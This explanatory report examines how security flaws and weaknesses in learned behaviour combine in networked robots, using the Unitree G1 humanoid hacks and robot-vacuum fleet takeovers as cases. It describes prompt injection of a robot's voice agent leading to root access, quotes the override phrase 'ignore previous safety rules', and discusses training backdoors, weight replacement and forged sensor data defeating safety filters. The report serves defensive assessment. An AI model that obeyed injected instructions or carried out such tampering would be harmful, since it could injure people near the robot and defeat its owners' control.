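# Combined Cyber and AI Risks in Mobile and Humanoid Robots

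## How networked, learning robots work and how cyber and AI risks combine

A mobile robot senses its surroundings, decides how to move, and travels on wheels or legs. Examples include robot vacuums, hospital delivery carts, four-legged patrol robots and humanoids, which are shaped roughly like a person and usually have two arms and two legs. Inside, they are much alike, with cameras and other sensors, one or more computers, motors, and a network that carries messages between these parts many times a second.

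For decades most robots were standalone machines that followed movements an engineer had programmed. Many now stay permanently connected to their manufacturer's servers, and models trained on data control a growing share of their behaviour. The connection exposes a robot to intruders, like any other computer, and the models sometimes act wrongly in situations their training did not cover. Security specialists assess intrusions and safety engineers assess accidents, often separately. The risks compound when a security flaw and a weakness in learned behaviour together create a danger that neither group would rate correctly on its own.

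### One command, from the phone to the motors

Suppose the owner of a humanoid robot asks it to fetch a cup from the kitchen table. The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 43 degrees of freedom (separately driven movements), is a useful example because Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took one apart and mapped its software in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*. The G1 as sold may not be able to carry out this request. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots that run on large pretrained models, describes in general terms the stages at which a robot decides what to do.

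The request starts in a phone app or on a server. Unitree's cloud includes a message server, a web interface and a service that helps the phone and the robot find each other. The account holder and the manufacturer normally have write access at this stage. The manufacturer's access is broad because software updates also arrive through the cloud, and the G1 launches its update services in the first group at start-up, before any that control movement.

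A radio link carries the request to the robot. The G1 accepts requests over Bluetooth at close range and over a network through WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in a web browser. Only the owner's paired phone should be able to send requests over this link. How well this restriction holds depends on what the robot checks during pairing, and researchers found a serious flaw in that step on the G1.

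Programs inside a robot exchange messages through software called middleware, most often ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which runs over the DDS protocol. One program publishes messages on a named channel, or topic, and any program that needs them subscribes. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that the G1's cameras, microphones and motion sensor all publish to DDS topics on the local network. Only the robot's own programs are meant to publish there. ROS 2 has tools to check identities, encrypt traffic and limit who may publish what, but if nobody has configured them, a program that can reach the network can subscribe and publish too. Support for the G1's version of ROS 2 ended in May 2023, more than two years before Mayoral-Vilches examined the robot.

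Next the robot decides what to do, in steps that Gong and colleagues write as functions. A perception module turns the state of the surroundings at time t into observations, o_t. A planning module combines the instruction u with the observations so far into a plan, p_t = G(u, o_≤t), for instance "walk to the table, find the cup, grasp it". A policy turns observations and plan into the next action, a_t = Π(o_≤t, p_t). A learned policy is one that a developer has trained, on data or by trial and error. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a learned policy that takes camera images and a sentence and outputs robot actions, so one model does both the planning and the acting.

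Far more people can influence this stage than the others. Anyone who can put an object in front of the camera or speak near the microphone can supply part of the input. The developer, everyone who contributed training data, and whoever ships the updates all affect the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

Low-level control then converts the action into motor commands that the body can carry out, c_t = K(a_t, x_t), where x_t is the robot's current state (joint angles, speeds and balance). On the G1, one service does most of this conversion and another estimates the state. This stage usually also enforces limits on speed, force and reach. Only the policy and the remote control should write to the controller, and both do so through the middleware. The motor drives accept commands only from the controller, unless someone opens the robot's chest and reaches the connectors. The robot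 moves, the sensors measure the result, and the loop begins again.

Root access is full control of a computer's operating system. Someone who has it on the robot's main computer can write to every stage that runs there, regardless of the rules that govern how the programs interact.

### What changes when the policy is learned

Engineers write down what a programmed controller should do in each case, so a reviewer can check it against its requirements. A learned policy has no such written rules, because an optimisation procedure produces it by adjusting the model's weights until its outputs resemble the demonstrations or earn the reward. More than one behaviour may meet that target, and the engineers do not choose which one the model learns. Gong and colleagues describe a well-known example from the video game CoinRun, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always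 at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end, as skilfully as before, because reaching the end had always meant getting the coin during training.

Without a specification to check against, developers rely on trials, which prove less than people tend to assume. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the true rate as potentially as high as 13.9 percent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 percent after 50. By the same formula, showing that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 clean trials.

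Substitutes for real-world trials can predict a robot's performance poorly. In one study cited by Gao and colleagues, how closely six versions of a robot policy matched recorded demonstrations correlated only weakly with their success on the real robot (0.31, where 1 is perfect). Results from a carefully matched simulation correlated much more strongly with real success (0.92), though only for the policies and tasks in that study.

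All these figures hold for conditions like those in the test. In their policy paper *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) stress the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting a model trained in simulation to behave as intended in a real room. They also argue that current rules for robots are poorly suited to systems that keep learning. After an update, a robot may behave differently from the version that passed the test. The weakness of learned behaviour is also a security problem, because an attacker can search for the input that the model handles worst, whereas a house produces unfamiliar inputs by chance. In experiments that Gao and colleagues summarise, a small visual patch in the camera's view cut the task success of VLA models by up to 100 percent in simulation, and researchers also tried such patches in physical settings.

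Programmed controllers are also vulnerable to intruders, and developers are moving away from them because they cannot handle unfamiliar settings such as a new kitchen. But a programmed controller can be built to reject commands outside its rules, whereas a learned policy will produce some movement for almost any image.

### Accidents, attackers, vulnerabilities and hazards

Safety deals with accidents, such as those caused by worn parts, misread scenes or bad luck, while security deals with deliberate harm. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety across all the layers of a robot, notes that Chinese has a single word for both, and that in robots accidents and attacks often have the same result. Its example is lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected light. An attacker's laser and a stray reflection can cause the same perceptual failure,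 and the robot may brake for an obstacle that does not exist. The distinction still matters when estimating risk, because stray reflections occur at some natural rate, whereas an attacker chooses when to act.

Security specialists count vulnerabilities, which are flaws that somebody could exploit. Public vulnerabilities are catalogued under CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, so that everybody can refer to the same flaw. Safety engineers instead count hazards, which are states of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to injury or damage, and neither list can be converted into the other.

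CVE-2023-52660 shows the problem. It is a fault in a camera driver for the main chip in the G1, and it lets a program already on the computer knock the camera system out. Mayoral-Vilches lists it as medium severity, which seems fair for a computer on a desk. Now suppose that a robot uses that driver for the camera with which it watches for people. If it is parked, losing the picture harms nobody. If it is carrying a hot drink through a nursery and its policy keeps acting on the last frame, the same flaw creates a hazard, and nothing in the CVE entry could have told the reader so. (The nursery is hypothetical, and nobody has reported such an incident with this flaw.)

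### Three ways the risks combine

A security flaw can give an intruder access to the policy's inputs, weights or outputs. Gong and colleagues describe work by Shaikh and colleagues on a vacuum robot that uses a language model in the cloud to choose its actions. An attacker who intercepted the connection could delete an obstacle from the description sent to the model, so that the model reasoned correctly from a false description of the room, or could replace the model's safe answer with an unsafe motor command. Anyone who controls the update channel, or a software package that the robot trusts, can get access to the weights. In such attacks the model may be working exactly as its developers intended. Feng and colleagues observe that these attacks are hard to catch because a forged message can pass every check on format and type and still be wrong for the robot's actual position or for that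 moment.

Attackers can sometimes exploit a robot's learned model without any conventional software flaw. In prompt injection, a model treats text, speech or an image from its surroundings as an instruction. Feng and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a poster that reads "ignore previous safety rules", which would not affect a classical robot but may redirect one that reads signs. The attacker does not need to break a password, and a scan for CVE numbers would find nothing. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so ordinary tests may miss it. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack in simulation and on some real robots. Gong and colleagues caution that a manipulated sentence matters only if it leads to an executable movement, and that evaluations so far cover particular tasks, platforms and simulated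 settings. This caution applies to much of the literature.

Cyber and AI risks combine least visibly when the assessment of one depends on an assumption that the assessment of the other does not protect. Many robots have, or could have, a safety filter between the policy and the motors. It estimates the current state, checks whether the next command would leave the set of safe states, and if so alters or replaces the command. Engineers can prove useful properties of such filters, provided the state estimate is sound. Suppose a person stands 0.4 metres away, but tampered sensor data makes the filter estimate the distance as 2 metres. The filter approves a fast arm movement, and its proof remains valid because it applies to the estimated distance rather than the true one.

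Plan checkers also depend on accurate information about the robot's surroundings. RoboGuard, which compares a language model's plans with safety rules before the robot acts, cut the success rate of attacks from 92.3 to 2.3 percent in tests where the attackers did not adapt to it. When they did adapt, the rate was between 2.5 and 5.2 percent. Gao and colleagues, who report these results, note that an attack can invalidate RoboGuard's rules by corrupting the scene description it works from.

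Security measures also depend on safety assumptions. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but it does not prove that the message is true. A compromised program with a valid certificate can still sign false ones. Encryption and identity checks also take time, and Feng and colleagues warn that delay can be dangerous in real-time control. A security team that adds them to fix a vulnerability could unknowingly make the robot react later than its safety calculation allows.

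### Attack chains across the layers

Feng and colleagues divide a robot into four layers: sensors and motors; operating system and middleware; algorithms and decisions; cloud services and data. They then trace how a problem that starts in one layer leads to movement in another, and identify six composite attack chains. For five of these, the survey also names accidental faults that follow the same path. This is perhaps its most useful contribution, because a single well-placed safeguard can then protect against both. The survey does not include the table's last column, which sorts the chains by the ways of combining described above.

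| Attack chain | Path to the physical world | Accidental faults on the same path | How the risks combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived sensors | False signal → perception and planning → unsafe route or collision | Fog, glare, calibration drift | Safety case assumes honest sensors |
| Compromised controller or firmware | Embedded software → control → overload or deviation | Wear, numerical errors, missed deadlines | Flaw gives access to outputs |
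| Forged messages in the middleware or by radio | Message channel → robot's picture of its own state → well-formed but unsafe action | Lost packets, clock drift, stale estimates | Flaw gives access to inputs and outputs |
| Compromised update | Cloud → firmware or model → lasting unsafe behaviour | Corrupted package, incompatible versions | Flaw gives access to weights |
| Injected task instruction | Misleading language → structured command → unauthorised action | Model error, forgotten precondition | Model is the way in |
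| Leaked cloud data | Images and maps → cloud → layout and routines of a home | None named | Indirect, as help for a later intrusion |

Feng and colleagues reconstructed the chains from published experiments, many of which tested one link, and they call their main examples illustrative rather than a complete classification. It is well established that a forged middleware message can move a robot, but for most of these rows, the claim that an attacker could complete the entire chain from a cloud account to an injury is inferred from separately tested links.

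In their review, Gong and colleagues divide the same problems differently, into four layers: the foundation model, the robot's own machinery, the supporting ecosystem of clouds, networks and suppliers, and governance. They assign each problem to the layer where it enters, even if the harm appears in another. A poisoned VLA model, for example, belongs to the model layer even though the robot's arm does the damage. Sorting the literature this way shows that defenders tend to place protection where the harm becomes visible, not where the problem enters. A monitor on the policy may block one dangerous movement, but the poisoned model stays in place and can propose another in the next task. They also found that research has grown faster on models and robot machinery than on the surrounding ecosystem, so the evidence is thinnest for the clouds, suppliers and fleet connections on which several of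 the chains depend.

### Why two separate estimates give the wrong total

A small calculation shows what goes missing when nobody joins the two assessments. All the numbers are invented. Say that the chance of an attack reaching a robot's policy in a given year is 0.02. The chance of a harmful event in that year is 0.001 if no attack occurs and 0.3 if one does. Then

P(harm) = 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.006 + 0.00098 = 0.00698.

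That is about seven times the 0.001 that attack-free testing would give, however thorough the testing was. The safety team's 0.001 and the security team's 0.02 are each correct for the conditions that team examined. Neither team has the 0.3, because estimating it requires knowing both what an intruder could reach and what the policy does once its inputs are false. Multiplying the two teams' figures treats attack and harm as independent and gives 0.02 × 0.001, or 2 in 100,000, as the probability of both in a year. The true figure in the example is 0.006, which is 300 times as much.

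The split also misdirects effort. If the developers halve the attack-free failure rate, the total falls from 0.00698 to 0.00649, a 7 percent reduction. Halving either the chance of an attack or the harm an attack does lowers the total to about 0.004, a 43 percent reduction.

A serious objection is that nobody knows the yearly chance of an attack, set here at 0.02. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) cites a survey that had found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid, so there is no record from which to estimate a rate, and attackers change their habits when a target becomes worth attacking. But the argument does not need a precise rate. With the other two numbers unchanged, attacks account for half of all harm once their yearly chance reaches about 1 in 300. An assessor who wants to leave attacks out has to show that the chance is well below that.

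An average also doesn't show how much the harm from connected robots can vary from year to year. If 1,000 robots with the invented figures above share one flaw, so that an attack reaches all of them or none, the expected number of harmful events is still about seven a year. But the fleet would have about one event a year in 98 years out of 100, and about 300 in each of the other two.

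## Unitree G1: wireless access to a humanoid's control computer

Security researchers have focused on Unitree largely because its robots are affordable and anyone can buy one. Between September 2025 and August 2026, four teams published flaws in the company's G1 humanoid or in the systems around it, and three of them gained root access without a cable. The main target on the G1 is the Locomotion PC, the computer that runs the motors, the camera and the speakers.

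### Alias Robotics' assessments, September 2025

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, mapped the G1's software by copying the robot's file system, reverse-engineering its main programs and recording what it sent over the network. He published his full report in September 2025, along with a shorter brief, *Cybersecurity AI*, written with the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre.

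The G1 encrypts the configuration files of its 26 background services in two layers. The outer layer uses a fixed key, and the researchers found the same key on several G1s, so anyone who extracts it from one of them can remove that layer on the others. The inner layer scrambles the files with a predictable number generator. The generator's starting value has only 32 bits, so a computer could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. However, the researchers had not fully worked out how the robot derives that value, and they left the inner layer partly unbroken. Reading the files would help an intruder plan an attack, but it would not by itself let them move the robot.

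The brief nevertheless rates the G1's security as the most mature its authors had seen in a commercial robot. That rating is hard to rely on because the comparison behind it lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, yet two of the brief's main findings are hard-coded keys.

Alias also found that the robot connects to two outside servers within five seconds of starting and sends them a status report every five minutes, without telling the user. In a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of running services. The abstract of the full report also lists audio and video among the data sent out. The brief describes microphone and camera data on the robot's internal channels, and software for streaming video to a cloud service, but the limited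 inspection it reports could not confirm that recordings left the robot.

Alias has shown that the G1 sends joint and battery data abroad without notice, but not that it secretly records conversations. Alias's own traffic figures do not settle the question. A 4.5-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages about 0.12 kilobits per second. The brief gives roughly 1,030 kilobits per second for the connection to the main server, more than 8,000 times as much, and does not explain the difference. The higher figure could reflect a short burst or a stream whose contents nobody captured.

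The third part of the work examined the robot as a base for attacking other systems. Alias installed CAI, its own software for finding and exploiting security flaws with a language model, on the G1's processor. CAI listed the robot's server connections and tried to log in anonymously to Unitree's message server, but the server rejected the attempt. CAI then prepared a login with the robot's own certificate. The researchers held back that step for ethical reasons, and no attack on another system took place.

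The brief concludes that humanoids need defences powered by CAI. Alias develops CAI, and the experiment tested no defence, so this conclusion is best read as a company recommending its own product. The findings about keys and network traffic don't depend on that recommendation. Alias reported them to Unitree before publication. According to *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026), Unitree replied at first and then stopped.

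### UniPwn: one key for every robot

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in how Unitree robots join a Wi-Fi network. During set-up, the owner's phone sends the network's name and password to the robot over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes several mistakes in that step. Every robot contained the same encryption keys, which Makris had posted publicly in July, and the identity check let in anyone who had them. The robot then passed the network name and password to its operating system without checking them for commands, and any commands they contained ran with root access. Web developers have known about this last kind of flaw, called command injection, for decades.

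An attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, about 30 metres according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, which relays a report by Tech Times. The flaw affected two four-legged robots, the Go2 and the B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and the H1, because they share firmware, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US vulnerability database. The entry in another database, GCVE (2025), traces the firmware of all Unitree models to a single codebase. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris told IEEE Spectrum that they ignored his attempts to warn them.

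The proof of concept that Makris and Finisterre published restarts the robot. Makris described worse attacks, such as installing hidden software that copies data and blocks new firmware, only as possibilities. Even a restart may be dangerous, because a humanoid has to balance actively and a G1 that loses its controller mid-step will probably fall. A Wi-Fi router with the same flaw would go offline for a minute. IEEE Spectrum does not report how many robots were tested.

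Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. A year later, according to Humanoid Guide, independent researchers had still not documented a public patch. This account is second-hand, and an undocumented patch may exist. In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch Bluetooth off.

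### DARKNAVY: from a spoken command to root access

In late 2025, DARKNAVY, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, demonstrated an attack on a Unitree humanoid costing about 100,000 yuan ($14,200) at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. According to Villpress' *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai used a spoken command to exploit the robot's AI agent, took control within minutes and had the robot walk forward and hit a mannequin. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) adds that this robot, which was online, then took over a second, offline one in under three minutes.

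DARKNAVY's own published account is a single paragraph. Qu, Xu and their colleague Xuangan Xiao presented the work in December 2025 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Their abstract confirms the most important claim. They used prompt injection against the "embodied AI agent" in Unitree's robots and obtained root access. They also exploited a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, and altered Unitree's software to unlock movements the company had disabled on consumer models.

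The abstract doesn't mention the mannequin or the second robot, so the evidence for both comes from press reports. It also doesn't specify which model obeyed the voice command. An investor's note, Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), identifies it as a G1, and the price is consistent with that model. Fanatical Futurist reports that the second robot was infected over NFC, the technology used for contactless payment. This is probably an error, because NFC works only across a few centimetres and the abstract lists Bluetooth, LoRa (a long-range radio), WebRTC and cloud services, but not NFC. "Near-field" may be a loose translation for a short-range link such as Bluetooth.

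There is better evidence that a compromised Unitree humanoid can move dangerously. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes how Qu repeated a takeover for a reporter. After about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. Then, at Qu's command, it rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that in such an attack, the attacker first gains control remotely, then bypasses the official remote control to drive the motors directly.

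A spoken sentence can lead to root access only if the language model follows an instruction from someone with no right to give it, and the surrounding software carries out the model's output with far more authority than a voice request needs. The abstract does not specify which function the researchers used to get from the model's output to root access. Separate assessments could easily underrate both weaknesses. A test of the model might record that a speaker can get it to do something odd, which sounds embarrassing rather than hazardous. A security review might give the privileged function a low priority because only the robot's own assistant can call it. Of all the published work on the G1 and its relatives, this comes closest to demonstrating that AI and cyber weaknesses can compound each other.

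### UniBLEed: two routes to root access

In February 2026, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two routes to root access on Unitree's Go2, which Laflamme and a colleague had found in a week. Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 and published the results on 27 August 2026 under the name UniBLEed.

UniBLEed consists of two flaws, both rated high-severity, that each give an attacker root access to the Locomotion PC. They affect the G1 EDU, the version sold for research and teaching, running firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, reports that Laflamme reproduced them on four robots. This is stronger evidence than most robot security research has, though all four robots had the same hardware revision.

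The first route, CVE-2026-76639, runs through chat_go, the service behind the G1's voice assistant. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) explains that the attacker has to be on the robot's network, either by Ethernet cable or through the robot's own Wi-Fi access point. *CVE-2026-76639* (INCIBE, 2026), the catalogue entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists three weaknesses. A bridge from the network into the robot's middleware did not check who was sending messages. Every program on the robot could read a fixed key. And chat_go, which accepts uploaded files as background knowledge for the assistant, did not check where a file's name would place it, a mistake known as path traversal. An attacker could therefore put a file into a folder that another service trusted, and that service would run it as root.

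The attack uses an AI feature, but the attacker does not have to deceive a model. The upload function would have been just as unsafe if it had stored music. DARKNAVY's attack, by contrast, worked because the model followed the attacker's instructions, so the two need different remedies. Checking file names completely fixes the vulnerability in chat_go. No equally simple check exists for speech, because an assistant that ignores spoken instructions is useless. In both cases, the assistant gave attackers a new way into a computer that also controls the robot's legs.

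The second route, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. By 2026, the set-up commands that UniPwn had abused required a key specific to each robot, so Unitree had evidently changed at least part of the older design. A nearby device could request an encrypted copy of this key without pairing, but only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the cloud decrypted keys for any logged-in account, not just the robot owner's, and that accounts were free.

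With the key, Laflamme could pass the robot's identity check and make it join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. He gained root access through a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for and overwrites neighbouring memory. To make this work reliably, he needed to know where the program sat in memory, which he found out using the first flaw. Either flaw leads to root access, but his demonstration of the Bluetooth route used both.

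In one part of the chain, Laflamme supplied an oversized Wi-Fi password, and the set-up script copied his text into a configuration file without treating it as plain data. Almost a year after UniPwn, the code that handled network names and passwords still contained the same general kind of mistake.

An attacker could exploit the Bluetooth flaw without pairing but needed the robot's key, so the official description, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), is misleading about credentials when it says an attacker can succeed "without pairing or credentials". For several months, Unitree's cloud gave that key to anyone who requested it.

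### Unitree's response and firmware 1.5.5.0

Unitree treated Laflamme very differently from Makris and Finisterre. It worked with him to check the fixes, and he called the collaboration close to ideal. By 6 August 2026 it had paid him $5,000, including $4,000 for the Bluetooth route. A later report gives the total as $6,700.

Unitree first changed its cloud service, which in July 2026 began checking that an account owned a robot before releasing the robot's key. This protected every G1 at once, including those whose owners never install updates. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the change blocks the exact attack Laflamme had demonstrated. A later version of the article notes that owners could still obtain their own robots' keys, and that the robot's unpaired Bluetooth access and buffer overflow remained when Laflamme published.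 According to Хакер, keys collected before July would also still work. An attacker could also use an owner's stolen account.

Those faults need new firmware, and there is little evidence that Unitree has fixed them. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not find a confirmed fixed version in any guidance from Unitree, and Хакер was also unsure on 2 September. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December, cites Laflamme as saying that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the chain. Laflamme had not checked the fix himself. The article treats UniBLEed as a single chain, so it is also unclear whether the update fixes the upload flaw in chat_go, which can be exploited without Bluetooth or the cloud. Owners should install 1.5.5.0 or later, but assessors should record the flaws as reportedly fixed and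 ask for a test.

### How far robot-to-robot spread was tested

The UniPwn and UniBLEed researchers both describe their attacks as wormable, meaning that a compromised robot could attack another without human help. *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026), from Novel Bits, a newsletter for Bluetooth developers, describes UniBLEed spreading from robot to robot "and so on indefinitely", but the tests were much smaller in scale.

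| Case | What each new robot requires | Largest test reported |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Bluetooth range and a key shared by the whole fleet | None between robots; the published proof restarts one robot |
| GEEKCon demonstration | A short-range wireless link; DARKNAVY's abstract gives no details | One robot to one other, according to the press |
| UniBLEed | Bluetooth range and the new robot's own key, obtained through Unitree's cloud | One robot to one other, in the same room |

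Nobody has reported a second hop, from an infected robot to a third. It would probably work, since the third robot runs the same software as the second. It is harder to judge whether an outbreak would grow. If an infected robot comes within range of n vulnerable robots before somebody cleans it, and infects each with probability s, it infects R = n × s others on average. An outbreak dies out if R stays below 1. Laflamme's test shows that s was above zero in one room. The test did not measure n, which is zero for the only G1 in a neighbourhood and might be 20 in a robotics laboratory. Even there, the infection stops spreading once every robot in the building has it, unless someone carries or walks one elsewhere.

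Both flaws are called "wormable", but the table also shows that they differ in how the spread could be stopped. Under UniBLEed, an infected robot needed a response from Unitree's server to infect each new robot, so Unitree could stop the spread centrally, and its change in July did. UniPwn needed no server because all the robots shared one key, so only new firmware on each robot could have stopped it. This made UniPwn the more dangerous design, although it was tested less. However, GCVE's entry for UniPwn marks the flaw as not automatable, which is hard to reconcile with a worm that spreads automatically. The assessors may have been considering attacks across the internet, where a flaw that requires someone nearby is difficult to automate.

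For a large fleet, the cloud flaw described in DARKNAVY's abstract matters more than any worm. If one weakness in a management service gives access to every connected G1, an attacker does not need the robots to be near each other. The abstract does not specify how many robots the team tested this on or whether Unitree has since fixed the flaw.

### What root access would allow against the robot's policies

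Most of these demonstrations ended once the researchers had root access. In a passage that Paganini quotes, Laflamme lists what an intruder could do next, including replacing the G1's image-recognition models or planting backdoors in them, tampering with its perception and movement software, and disabling collision detection. He adds that a robot of about 90 pounds (41 kg) could seriously injure a child. None of the published accounts describes him carrying out these attacks. They are plausible, but they differ in difficulty and in the traces they leave.

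**Overriding outputs.** This is the only one of the three that researchers have shown on a real Unitree humanoid, in DARKNAVY's demonstration to Yicai Global. The robot rushed forward and threw a punch without falling over, as far as the account goes, so some balance controller was still working. Qu's team may have supplied one, but they may equally have left the robot's own walking software running and told it where to go. In that case they would have had no reason to defeat the policy, because it could carry out an intruder's commands as well as an owner's. The robot had also stopped responding to its remote control, so a stop command sent that way would presumably have failed.

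**Altering inputs.** An intruder with root access could also feed the policy false observations. The Alias brief found that the G1's internal messages travel unencrypted, so anyone on the local network can read them. Forging convincing messages is much harder. A balance policy reads the motion sensor many times a second, and forged readings that contradict the joint data would probably just make the robot fall. A false camera image fed to a manipulation policy would be harder to notice, since the arm may move smoothly while reaching for the wrong object. No published test has tried either attack on a G1.

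**Replacing weights.** A policy's weights are stored in a file, which anyone with root access can overwrite. An intruder would also need a working replacement, since random weights would make the robot twitch and fall. Robotics developers already swap controllers on the G1 routinely. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, for a free robot-learning toolkit, explains how to run a learned walking controller for the G1 in simulation and steer it with a gamepad. An intruder could start from a published policy like that one instead of training a new one.

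In the closest demonstration, DARKNAVY altered Unitree's software to unlock disabled movements. This showed that someone who can rewrite the software can remove the limits it imposes. The demonstration did not involve the weights of a learned policy.

An attacker might also try to deliver a tampered model through the update system to reach many robots without visiting each one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in the encryption of Unitree's firmware updates that could let an outsider alter a package so that robots still accept it. The entry, published in February 2026, applied to all Unitree products at the time. It notes that nobody had publicly documented a way to insert such a package into the update process, so this attack path is also incomplete.

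Crude versions of all three attacks would be obvious, and they would be just as dangerous on a robot that runs programmed instructions instead of a learned policy. A learned policy makes subtle tampering harder to notice, because its owner already expects it to fail now and then. Suppose a manipulation policy drops or knocks over an object in 5 percent of tasks, and an intruder replaces it with a version that does so in 8 percent. The owner would have to score about 380 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the change, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Until then, each accident would look like an ordinary error by the policy, and the developers might respond by collecting more training data.

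A security check can detect the replaced weights in one comparison, while a behavioural check would take 380 tasks. The developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, and the owner can check the robot's file against it. The check has to run on hardware that the intruder does not control, because someone with root access to the Locomotion PC could falsify the result of any program running there. It also covers only the weights, so it would not detect an intruder who leaves the file alone and forges the camera images.

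## Robot vacuums and a patrol robot: security failures in deployed machines

Most of the G1 attacks took place on robots that the researchers controlled. There is less evidence about robots already at work in homes and on patrol, and headlines often present the number of robots an intruder could have reached as the number taken over. For one brand of vacuum, an intruder may have been able to reach more than 600,000 robots, but the only ones known to have been accessed belonged to the researcher.

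### Ecovacs: strangers driving household robots

In May 2024, strangers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several US homes. That October, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that attackers had shouted racial slurs at a Minnesota family through one vacuum's speaker and used another to chase a dog around a Los Angeles house. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from one website on another. The camera also required a PIN, but researchers had shown in 2023 that only the phone app checked it, so attackers could bypass it. Press reports identified a handful of affected homes, but the total is unknown.

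The US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory, *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025), the following January. GCVE's *CVE-2024-52329* (2025) describes a related flaw in the phone app. The app's software for some robots did not properly check that it was connected to Ecovacs, so someone who intercepted the connection could copy the owner's login token. The entry lists version 3.0.0 as unaffected and rates exploitation as proof of concept only, meaning there is a working demonstration but no known attacks. Reused passwords have no such entry because they are not a flaw in any product. If Ecovacs is right that reused passwords were the cause, a catalogue of software flaws would not include the first step in the only case here in which strangers drove robots around people's homes.

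### DJI and Shark: one robot's credentials for a whole fleet

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that identified him as its owner (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026). The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

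Briefly's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, an extract from The Verge's original report, describes a live demonstration in which thousands of the robots sent routine status messages to the demonstrator. He could also have opened their cameras and microphones. The privacy association IAPP mentions only one vacuum besides his own that he watched at work, and the journalist who owned it had agreed to the test. No account describes him driving anyone else's vacuum.

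The flaw was on DJI's servers, so owners had nothing to install. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that the fix was still incomplete when the story broke. According to Particle.news' *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*, DJI says it found the problem itself in late January and corrected it in early February. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI nevertheless promised Azdoufal $30,000.

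Shark's vacuums had a similar flaw on a much larger scale. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 opened a vacuum he had bought and copied its certificate, the file that identifies it to Shark's service on Amazon's cloud. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) explains that Shark had not restricted the certificate to that one robot. Anyone who held it could send commands that other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region would run with root access. Tokay0 tried this on a different model he had also bought and watched through its camera as it drove around.

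He then observed one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. The robots behind 673,816 of them (44 percent) sent a reply that he takes as confirmation that they would run such commands. He says he tested the attack only on his own vacuums.

The vacuum he attacked had newer firmware and a certificate correctly restricted so that nobody could use it against other robots. But the vacuum still obeyed commands sent with the older model's certificate, so buying the newer model did not protect an owner as long as older, badly configured vacuums remained in the region.

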